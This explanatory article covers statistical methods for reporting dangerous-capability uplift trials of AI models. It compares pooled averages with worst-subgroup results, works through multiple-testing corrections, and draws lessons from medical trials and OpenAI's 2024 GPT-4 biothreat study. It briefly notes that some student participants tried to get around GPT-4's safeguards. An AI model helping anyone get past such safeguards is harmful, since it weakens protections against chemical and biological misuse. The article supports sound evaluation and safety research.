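# Averages versus worst subgroups in reporting dangerous capability results

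## What pooled and subgroup results are, and how each can mislead

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause serious harm or help someone cause it. Some evaluations give questions or computer tasks to the AI system alone. Others give people a harmful task, or a safe substitute for one, and compare how well those with AI and those without it perform. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that many leading AI companies have committed to running them regularly. The companies cite the results when they tell the public how risky a new model is.

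One evaluation usually covers several weapons or kinds of attack, several steps within each, and participants with different training. Researchers can average all the results into one pooled effect. They can also report a separate result for each subgroup, meaning any set of people, tasks or topics that they analyse separately. Both can mislead readers. An average over ten topics can be near zero even when AI doubles people's success in one of them, and the largest of ten separate results can be large just by chance.

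### Uplift and the control group

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the comparison resources, usually the internet alone. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) explains why the comparison is needed. Large language models such as GPT-4 could produce information relevant to biological weapons, but so could a search engine, so an alarming answer did not show that the model had added anything. OpenAI therefore randomly assigned half its participants to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. The company reported afterwards that the internet held more dangerous material than it had realised.

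A study of this kind is a randomised controlled trial. Because chance decides who gets the AI, the two groups (the "arms" of the trial) should be alike on average in skill and motivation, so any gap between their results comes from the AI or from chance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 76 novices in a biology laboratory to use ordinary online resources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and 77 to use the same resources plus leading AI models. They blocked AI on the control group's laptops and network, because controls who use AI shrink the measured uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's output.

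The word "uplift" has no settled meaning, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to help for bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next.

Researchers also differ over whether to express uplift as a difference or a ratio. If success rises from 20% to 40%, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 2. If it rises from 2% to 4%, the ratio is still 2 but the difference is only 2 points. Two subgroups can look identical on one scale and very different on the other. This happens often in medicine. In *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025) examined 23 analyses that claimed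 treatment effects varied with patients' baseline risk. In 13 of them, the variation appeared only in the absolute differences.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison across tasks with different scoring. If no control participant could do the task, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a flag for a new capability. This flag can be wrong in small subgroups, where the controls may all fail by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a group of ten controls will contain no successes about 60% of the time.

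### An average is a weighted sum

Suppose a study has k subgroups. Write d for the effect in a subgroup (the success rate with AI minus the success rate without) and w for the subgroup's share of the study. Then

pooled effect = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

with weights that add up to 1. Two things follow directly. A large effect in a subgroup with a small weight nearly vanishes from the total, and effects in opposite directions cancel. Less obviously, the weights come from the study's design. If researchers recruit equal numbers for ten topics, each topic counts for a tenth, even if nearly every real attacker would choose the same one.

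Statisticians speak of a heterogeneous treatment effect when the true size of an effect differs between people, tasks or topics. Doctors have dealt with this for decades, because they treat individual patients using averages estimated in trials. Selby and colleagues point out that some patients gain nothing from a drug that succeeded in its trial, and that some may benefit from a drug that failed. According to *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes*, the average is often unrepresentative for a large proportion of patients, since a few people may carry most of the risk that a treatment could reduce. But Selby and colleagues also warn that the usual way of analysing subgroups, comparing one pair after another, is at great risk of both false alarms and missed effects.

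### Chance and the two kinds of error

A few statistical terms recur in every study of this kind. Their definitions here follow *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016).

- **P-value:** the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. By convention researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less.
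- **Confidence interval:** a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers computed 95% intervals over and over in valid studies, 95% of them would contain the true effect.
- **Statistical power:** the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real.
- **False positive and false negative:** a false positive is a finding of an effect that does not exist, and a false negative is a failure to find one that does.

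A p-value above 0.05 does not rule out an effect. In a small study, even a large effect can miss significance, and only the confidence interval shows which effect sizes remain plausible. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these statistics are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

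### The same study with two different truths

Suppose a trial covers ten topics. In each topic, 100 people use only the internet and 100 use both the internet and AI, so each arm has 1,000 people. Without AI, the success rate is 20% in every topic. For simplicity, assume the measured rates equal the true ones.

To judge whether a rise could be chance, analysts divide it by its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. The result is z, and a z above about 1.96 corresponds to p below 0.05. For two groups of n people with success rates p₀ and p₁, the standard error is √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n].

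In the first of two hypothetical studies, AI raises the success rate on one of ten topics from 20% to 40% and has no effect on the other nine. The pooled rate rises from 20% to 22%. With 1,000 people per arm, the standard error of that 2-point rise is 1.8 points, so z is about 1.1. For the one topic that changed, the rise is 20 points with a standard error of 6.3, so z is about 3.2. In the second study, AI raises the success rate on every topic from 20% to 24%.

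| | One topic rises to 40% | All ten topics rise to 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rise | 2 points | 4 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 5.6 | 0.4 to 7.6 |
| Pooled test | z = 1.1, p = 0.27 | z = 2.2, p = 0.03 |
| Rise within a topic | 20 points in one, none in nine | 4 points in each |
| 95% confidence interval | 7.6 to 32.4 (the topic that rose) | −7.5 to 15.5 |
| Topic test | z = 3.2, p = 0.002 (the topic that rose) | z = 0.7, p = 0.49 |

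In the first version, AI doubles the success rate in one topic, but the pooled result is not statistically significant. The result for that topic alone is significant, even if the researchers multiply its p-value by ten to account for running ten tests. A report that gave only the pooled figure could truthfully state that AI produced no significant uplift. The researchers would need about 6,500 people per arm, instead of 1,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point pooled rise.

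In the second version, the pooled test detects the effect but none of the ten topic tests does. Someone who read only the topic results might conclude that nothing had happened, although all ten estimates are in the same direction. Detecting a 4-point rise in a single topic with 80% power takes roughly 1,700 people per arm in that topic.

Ordinary random error makes the second version even more misleading, because it creates about a two-in-three chance that at least one of the ten topics shows a rise that passes the uncorrected 0.05 test. A reader would then conclude that AI helps with that topic and not with the others, when it helps equally with all of them. Greenland and colleagues describe the same mistake with two trials that agree perfectly, each measuring a difference of exactly 3. The first has p = 0.13 and the second p = 0.003, only because the second has half the standard error.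 To claim that two subgroups differ, researchers have to test the difference itself, using an interaction test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that this takes about four times the sample needed to detect a main effect.

How strict the tests should be depends on which kind of error is worse, and researchers disagree about that. OpenAI wrote that in evaluations of model risk, false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues agree, and ask for studies with at least 95% power and for lenient corrections, with the raw p-values printed next to the corrected ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets the threshold for new causal claims at p below 0.005, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. In the ten-topic example, a test at 0.05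 misses the topic that doubled about 12% of the time, and a test at 0.005 misses it about 36% of the time. A lenient test seems better for deciding whether to test further, where a false positive wastes some time and money, and a strict one seems better for claims that other people will treat as established.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, with an internet-only control group in each domain. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Uplift counted as "material" only if it was significant after correction for multiple tests, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when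 they used AI to revise a plan they already had. Only the radiological domain met this standard. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so averaging them would have partly cancelled the changes.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that "each domain must be evaluated independently". That seems right, but their negative results are weaker evidence than their positive one. The groups in the other three domains had fewer than 50 people each, and a result had to meet several criteria at once. The study did not confirm material uplift in those domains, but it did not rule it out either. In the chemical domain, the help with operational planning came close to the threshold.

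### How harm adds up

Statistics alone cannot settle which summary to report. In the ten-topic example the second version has twice the pooled effect of the first, and whether it is also twice as dangerous depends on what the successes lead to. A simple formula helps:

expected harm = sum over groups of (number of people who try × chance of success × harm per success)

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this calculation for each route to harm, once with AI and once without, and adds up the differences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) names three ways AI can raise the total. "Volume uplift" means more attacks, "efficacy uplift" means a better chance that each attack works, and "target uplift" means the ability to go after larger and better defended victims. An uplift trial normally measures only the change in the chance of success.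 Estimates of the other two factors have to come from other sources, and those factors can easily matter more.

A deliberately started epidemic could kill so many people that a second or third attacker would be almost irrelevant, so the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is what matters. Attackers who can choose their method will look for the one that works best. If the ten topics are ten alternative weapons, the first version is more dangerous, because an attacker who picks well has a 40% chance of success instead of 24%. For tests of AI systems alone, McCaslin and colleagues similarly argue that a model's maximum score may deserve more weight than its mean, because a single dangerous answer could have serious consequences.

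The conclusion reverses if the ten topics are stages of one project and the attacker must complete them all. If the stages are independent, the chance of finishing is the ten success rates multiplied together. Doubling the success rate at one stage doubles that chance, while raising all ten rates from 20% to 24% multiplies it by 1.2¹⁰, or about six. So even where one success would be catastrophic, the strongest single result may not be the one to worry about if the subgroups are required steps rather than alternatives.

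Two attempts to quantify this kind of risk show how much a modest shift can matter. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies around 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends almost entirely on the last term of the formula. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several capabilities, including the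 ability to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both reports rely on very uncertain judgements about hypothetical systems.

**Harm may grow with the number of successful attackers.** In fraud and much ordinary cybercrime, twice as many successful attacks do roughly twice the damage. An average is then the right kind of summary, and the second version of the example is twice as bad as the first, with 40 extra successes per 1,000 attempts rather than 20. But the weights have to reflect what attackers do and how much harm each success causes. If 90% of real attackers worked in the one topic where success doubled, the average rise would be 18 points, rather than the 2 points calculated with the study's equal weights.

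**A small pooled effect may be dangerous if it applies to many people.** In political persuasion, for example, a single changed mind rarely matters, but a campaign that moves 1% of ten million voters has changed 100,000 minds. A study too small to detect that effect falsely reassures readers.

### Three things "worst subgroup" can mean

People who ask for the worst subgroup instead of the average may mean any of three things, and a single study can yield a different result for each.

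The first is the subgroup with the largest measured effect. Anyone can read it off a table, which is probably why writers favour it in reports and headlines. It is also the most affected by luck. In the second version of the example, every topic has a true rise of 4 points, but with ordinary random error the highest of the ten measured rises would average about 13. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

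The second is the subgroup with the largest true effect, which nobody observes directly. Small subgroups give noisy estimates, which tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking, so the subgroup with the largest measured effect may not be the one with the largest true effect. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two kinds of medical prediction model perform in different groups of patients, and it found the largest measured gap in a group with substantial statistical uncertainty. In one set of simulations, the researchers planted a failure in a known subgroup and checked which ranking would find it. Ranking by the size of the gap alone put the right subgroup first in 11.4% of runs, while ranking by the paper's own vulnerability index did so in 74.6%.

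The third is the subgroup where the effect does the most harm, which depends on the whole formula. Suppose AI adds 20 successes per 100 attempts at an attack that kills ten people, and 2 per 100 at one that kills 10,000. The first effect is ten times larger and much easier to detect, but it adds 200 expected deaths per 100 attempts, while the second adds 20,000. The Amazon study doesn't settle which subgroup has the most harmful effect either. Radiological planning had the clearest measured uplift, but a radiological device does its damage near where someone sets it off, while a contagious pathogen spreads. A much smaller uplift in biology could therefore do more harm, even one too small to detect in groups of fewer than 50 people.

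## Two subgroup findings from medicine, one false and one real

A striking result in one subgroup of a drug trial can be false or real. In one trial, aspirin seemed useless for people born under two signs of the zodiac, but this finding was false. A real finding came from another trial, where every confirmed allergic reaction to an HIV drug occurred in the 6% of patients who carried a particular gene variant.

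### Aspirin and star signs

The false finding comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, randomly assigned 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals to receive a month of daily aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. Aspirin clearly worked, with 9.4% of the patients on aspirin dying of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those on placebo (p < 0.00001).

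The researchers then divided the patients by birth sign. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) explains that they got their result by looking at all 12 signs, picking the ones where aspirin looked least promising, and combining them.

| Birth sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo | Odds of death with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | 9% higher (not significant) |
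| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 | 28% lower |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | 23% lower |

Among Capricorns, aspirin appeared to halve mortality.

The group printed the star-sign result to discredit subgroup results that sounded more sensible. Aspirin also seemed not to help diabetics or people who had already had a heart attack, and these differences were about as large as the astrological one. A doctor could easily think of a biological reason for either. But there was weak evidence from another trial of the opposite pattern for diabetics, and among people with an earlier heart attack, aspirin clearly reduced further attacks (38 of 1,454 patients against 66 of 1,483). The group suggested reading all its subgroup results as "evidence that such analyses are potentially misleading". It wrote that the best estimate for any one star sign was the result for all patients.

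A significance test would not have exposed the problem. An interaction test comparing Gemini and Libra with the other ten signs gives a p-value of about 0.002, which looks convincing. But the researchers chose those two signs after seeing the data, and 12 signs make 66 possible pairs. Multiplying by 66 to correct for this raises the p-value to about 0.12. Readers who saw only the final comparison would not have known to make that correction.

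### Abacavir and one gene variant

Doctors diagnose a hypersensitivity reaction in 5 to 8% of patients who take the HIV drug abacavir, usually with some mix of fever, rash, stomach trouble and breathing problems. These patients must stop the drug immediately and permanently, because taking it again can be life-threatening. In 2002, two research groups independently reported that the reactions were concentrated in carriers of HLA-B\*57:01, a variant of an immune system gene. Several later studies agreed, but many were small or retrospective, or had no control group from the same period.

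The PREDICT-1 trial, reported in *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008), tested whether screening for the variant would prevent the reactions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,956 patients in 19 countries to two groups. In the screening group, carriers did not get abacavir. In the control group, everyone was eligible for the drug, and the researchers tested stored blood for the variant afterwards. Neither patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group. Because the symptoms resemble those of infections and of reactions to other drugs, the researchers also checked the diagnoses with a skin patch test some weeks later.

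| | Screening group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction diagnosed by a doctor | 27 of 803 (3.4%) | 66 of 847 (7.8%) |
| Reaction confirmed by patch test | 0 of 802 | 23 of 842 (2.7%) |

In the control group, 23 of 48 carriers had a confirmed reaction (48%, 95% confidence interval 33 to 63%), and none of the 794 non-carriers did. The pooled rate of 2.7% was not close to either group's risk, because it averaged a risk of about one in two for carriers with a risk near zero for everyone else.

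Without the patch test, the gene test would have seemed to miss more than half of all cases, because only 30 of the 66 control patients whom doctors diagnosed were carriers. All 23 patients whose reactions the patch test confirmed were carriers. Mallal and colleagues note that false diagnoses had earlier led researchers to conclude, wrongly, that the gene test missed cases in populations where the variant is rare. A noisy measure of the outcome can hide a real subgroup effect in any trial, including one where graders score attack plans.

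The trial had weaknesses. About 85% of the patients analysed were white. GlaxoSmithKline, the drug's maker, paid for the study, and Mallal owned a company with a patent pending on the gene test. But an independent committee scored the patch tests without knowing who carried the variant, and other evidence supported the result. In *First large, multicenter, open-label study utilizing HLA-B\*5701 screening for abacavir hypersensitivity* (2008), which covered a racially diverse North American population, doctors suspected a reaction in less than 1% of screened patients. That year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended screening before treatment.

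### How medicine judges a subgroup claim

The abacavir finding had a plausible mechanism, since laboratory studies had shown that the drug provokes an immune response that depends on this variant. Researchers had also predicted the result, seen it in several earlier studies, and found a difference far too large to be due to chance. The star-sign result had an impressive p-value, but it had no plausible mechanism, and nobody had predicted it or seen it in earlier studies.

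Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, turned considerations like these into a questionnaire called ICEMAN. They started from 36 criteria that they had found in 150 publications, and 17 potential users tested drafts. Medical reviewers still use it. For *Oral Misoprostol Versus Vaginal Dinoprostone for Labor Induction*, two people independently rated every subgroup result with it. The version for single trials has five questions, which the two cases answer very differently:

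| ICEMAN question, in short | Aspirin and birth sign | Abacavir and the gene variant |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | No | Yes, and they built the trial around it |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | No | Yes, from several studies |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | Apparently (p about 0.002) | Yes |
| Did they test few subgroup variables, or allow for the number? | No | Yes, one variant |
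| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs on a continuous measure such as age? | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Users then rate the claim on a scale from very low credibility (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%). According to the manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020), two clear failures should usually limit a claim to "low", whatever the other answers are. For a claim rated "low", doctors should use the overall result for every subgroup. The star-sign claim clearly fails the first and fourth questions, so it should be rated no higher than "low" despite its small p-value.

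Many claims fall between these extremes. The manual's worked example is tranexamic acid, a drug for severe bleeding after injury. Treatment within an hour cut the risk of bleeding to death by 32%, but treatment after three hours appeared to raise it by 44%. The interaction test gave p < 0.0001, and the investigators had specified the time bands in advance. The manual still rates the claim as only moderately credible, partly because no earlier trial had shown the same pattern.

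ICEMAN has two limits that matter for tests of dangerous capabilities. Nobody has checked its ratings against what later trials found, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup results. Schandelmaier and colleagues also designed it only for claims that subgroups differ, so a developer could not use a low rating to show that its model gives equal help with every kind of weapon.

### Why the largest estimate is usually too large

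The winner's curse inflates real subgroup effects as well as false ones, because the subgroup with the largest estimate has usually had an error in its favor. The exaggeration is easy to calculate when all the true effects are zero. If estimates are measured in standard errors and Φ(z) is the probability that one estimate falls below z, then the probability that all n independent estimates fall below z is Φ(z)ⁿ. This gives the distribution of the largest estimate, and therefore its average. The third column below converts that average to percentage points for a trial with 100 people per arm and a 20% success rate, where the standard error is 5.7 points.

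| Number of estimates | Average of the largest, in standard errors | The same, in percentage points | Chance that the largest exceeds 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8.7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 10.6 | 40% |

So if AI gave no help on any of 20 topics, the best-looking topic would still show a rise of more than 10 points on average. Four times as many participants would halve the figures in the third column. The curse also weakens when one subgroup is far ahead of the rest. Carriers would have had the highest reaction rate in nearly any repeat of the abacavir trial, so singling them out added almost no bias.

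### Fresh samples, split samples and corrected estimates

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) compares the remedies using JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Twelve sites showed small and statistically insignificant effects on earnings. At the other, in San Jose, people offered the programme earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. In simulations based on these results, the usual estimate for whichever site came out best was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

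The simplest remedy is to test the finding on a fresh sample. The US Department of Labor tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than their controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. New data remove the selection bias, but they cost money and can differ from the old data in other ways. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes mixed results in stroke medicine. Pooled data from three trials suggested that the clot-dissolving drug alteplase still worked 3 to 4.5 hours after a stroke, and a new trial confirmed it. Five trials of another drug suggested a benefit within six hours, but the follow-up trial did not confirm it.

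Sample splitting needs no new participants. Researchers choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its effect with the rest. This removes the winner's curse from the estimate but makes the choice less reliable, because it uses less data. In the JOBSTART simulations, splitting the data in half reduced the average true effect at the chosen site by more than 25%. This is a serious drawback for a safety test, since researchers using half the data will more often pick the wrong subgroup as the most dangerous.

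Andrews and colleagues propose to use all the data and correct for the selection. San Jose won because its estimate was higher than the runner-up's, so one of their methods treats that estimate as a draw from a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The cut changes little if the winner is far ahead, but if the two estimates are close, the correction is large and the confidence interval can become extremely wide. For most purposes they recommend a hybrid version, which limits the width but is reliable only on average over all the sites that might have won.

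In another of their examples, which selects promising neighbourhoods in 50 American areas by how much children who grow up there later earn, the choice of method matters a lot:

| Method | Average estimated gain, in income percentile points | Average width of the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.3 | 1.1 |
| Hybrid | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Conditional on the actual winner | 8.2 | 21.5 |

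A subgroup effect can be real and still not carry over to other places. In JOBSTART, the corrections hardly changed the San Jose estimate. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the failed replication, though they had to reconstruct the standard errors because the original data are no longer available. The San Jose programme had also succeeded in a separate trial, possibly because of its ties to local employers.

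Newer methods correct for selecting the winner with less loss of precision. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a small, controlled amount of randomness to the choice of winners. In one simulation, an older conditional method produced intervals about six times as long as theirs. They also argue that if a drug is singled out because it came first, claims about it need a method that is reliable for that specific winner. By the same reasoning, so does a report that names one type of weapon as the most worrying. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction depends on the decision at stake, and for many decisions nobody has yet identified an optimal one.

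### Side effects and claims of benefit

Drug regulators apply stricter statistical rules to claimed benefits than to possible side effects. Their main statistical guideline, ICH E9, which American, European and Japanese regulators adopted in 1998, says companies should name a trial's main outcome in advance and control the risk of a false positive. For side effects, companies can use p-values across many measures to flag differences that deserve a closer look. The guideline says corrections for multiple testing are still appropriate in formal tests of harm, but that missing a harm is usually the bigger concern. European guidance on multiple testing from 2002 goes further and calls corrections counterproductive when the tests serve only to flag possible risks.

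There are good reasons for the difference. Companies usually size a trial to detect the benefit, so it has little power to detect rare harms, and correcting for hundreds of possible side effects would leave it with almost none. A false alarm leads to more research, while a missed harm can affect every future patient. In ISIS-2, seven patients on streptokinase had confirmed brain haemorrhages, against none on placebo (p < 0.02). Correcting for just four comparisons would have made this result non-significant, but the group still reported it as a side effect, which seems right for a drug that dissolves clots.

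Strict rules for benefits can also hurt a subgroup, if regulators expect separate proof of benefit for each one. A 1978 trial of aspirin after minor strokes included only 179 women among its 585 patients and seemed to show that aspirin prevented strokes only in men. The FDA then approved this use for men alone and did not include women until 1998, according to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*. Later studies did not find this difference between the sexes, according to the ICEMAN manual. Peto argued in 2011 that many regulators still paid "far too much attention" to such irregularities.

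Weaker subgroup evidence is enough to raise an alarm about a harm, but regulators want more before they accept a conclusion. Under ICH E9, they are unlikely to accept any claim about efficacy or safety that rests only on exploratory subgroup results. Abacavir went through both stages, with the first reports in 2002 and a randomised trial six years later. AI developers could do the same by first reporting a large apparent effect for one type of weapon, even if it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and then testing that weapon type again with more people.

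## OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 study and the correction for many tests

In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find information about creating biological threats. Critics accused the company of correcting so strictly for the number of tests that a real effect no longer counted as statistically significant. The aspirin trial showed the opposite danger, of searching many subgroups for the strangest result. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study's results are of little use for judging current models. But developers still run trials like this one, with few participants and many outcomes, and statisticians still disagree about how to analyse them.

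### The design and the results

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 used the internet alone and 25 used the internet and GPT-4. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each of the study's stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Everyone attempted all five tasks in one session of up to five hours.

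The experts had a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. Any comparison between experts and students therefore mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of the safeguards.

Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored every answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time each task took and how difficult participants found it. Two of the five metrics moved:

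| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI warned that completeness might have risen only because people with a chatbot write down more. It found no clear change in innovation, time or difficulty.

OpenAI ran a separate one-sided t-test, which tests only for an improvement, for each combination of metric, task and cohort. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests. After OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for significance as the number of tests rises, none of the differences was significant. A full correction for 50 tests would have required p-values below 0.001, but OpenAI did not state what number it used. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that this was too small to be conclusive.

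However, according to a footnote to the accuracy result, "this difference would be statistically significant" if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple tests. The footnote does not specify which difference, but it probably means the one for the experts or for both cohorts combined. The students' gain is unlikely to be the one meant. With 25 people per arm, a rise of 0.25 points could pass a one-sided test only if the students' average scores had a standard deviation of about half a point or less, which would be unusually uniform on a ten-point scale.

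Contrary to the usual pattern, the pooled result was worrying, and dividing the results into many small tests made the study look reassuring.

### How the corrections work

If there is no real effect, a single test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance that m independent tests all avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false positive is called the family-wise error rate. With a threshold of α for each test, it is

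family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

For 50 tests at the 0.05 level, this comes to 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold, α, by the number of tests, m. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances, so running m tests at α/m keeps it at or below α. This holds even if the tests are correlated, but the correction is then stricter than necessary. OpenAI's tests were almost certainly correlated, since the same people did all five tasks and the graders scored the same answers for accuracy and completeness.

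Correcting for many tests reduces statistical power. The last column below gives the power of a one-sided test with 25 people per arm if the true effect is half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

| Number of tests | Family-wise error rate if uncorrected | Bonferroni threshold | Power of each test after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 55% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 29% |
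| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 21% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 9% |

Even without a correction, OpenAI had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a medium effect on one task. With a full correction, it would have missed such an effect about ten times out of eleven. Reaching 80% power with the full correction would have taken about 125 people in each arm, or 500 in all. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects.

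Splitting the data by task also reduced statistical power, even before any correction for multiple tests. When researchers average a person's scores on five tasks, good and bad luck on individual tasks partly cancel out. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores on every task by half a standard deviation, and people's scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.5. A single uncorrected test of the average would then have had about 74% power with the same 25 people per arm.

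The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections are less strict than Bonferroni's. Hall's university slides, *Multiple Comparisons & Simultaneous Inference*, group all three as general methods. All are easy to do by hand. For example, if five tests have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.048 and 0.30, the first four are significant at the 0.05 level without correction.

- **Bonferroni** compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01.
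- **Holm** starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/5. If it passes, the next faces 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on. At the first failure the procedure stops, and all the remaining results count as non-significant.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** gives the smallest p-value a limit of 0.05 × 1/5, the second 0.05 × 2/5, and so on up to 0.05. The analyst starts from the largest p-value and works down to the first one that is within its limit. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant.

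| P-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 (pass) | 0.01 (pass) | 0.01 (pass) |
| 0.012 | 0.01 (fail) | 0.0125 (pass) | 0.02 (pass) |
| 0.020 | 0.01 (fail) | 0.0167 (fail, stop) | 0.03 (pass) |
| 0.048 | 0.01 (fail) | – | 0.04 (fail) |
| 0.30 | 0.01 (fail) | – | 0.05 (fail) |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Holm's method controls the same family-wise error rate as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer effects. Benjamini-Hochberg finds more because it instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. An analyst who uses it accepts that a few findings on a long list may be wrong.

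The methods also give different results on real data. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) analysed a programme of home visits and child care for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight American sites. The effect on test scores was significant at seven sites without correction, at six with Benjamini-Hochberg and at five with Bonferroni.

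Holm's method would not have changed OpenAI's conclusion. Its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so if no p-value passes Bonferroni, none passes Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg could have changed the conclusion, because with 50 tests it would have counted ten p-values of 0.01 or less as significant, even if none was below 0.001.

### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, responded with an essay arguing that the study should leave readers "more worried than comforted". He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction, which he wrote is for fishing expeditions, in which a scientist tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports the one that worked. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, he argued, that access to the model makes people more accurate, and a simple test of total accuracy would have been enough. Marcus called the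 result the reverse of p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one is significant. He guessed that the mistake was inadvertent.

This objection is strong, and even people who usually defend corrections accept its core. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, attacks the literature against corrections, but doubts that any competent statistician would adjust a study's main test for a set of descriptive follow-up tests. The FDA's text of the ICH E9 guideline for drug trials likewise says it is sometimes preferable to avoid the problem of multiple tests in advance, by naming one key outcome or using a summary measure. Total accuracy would have been a natural choice for OpenAI's study.

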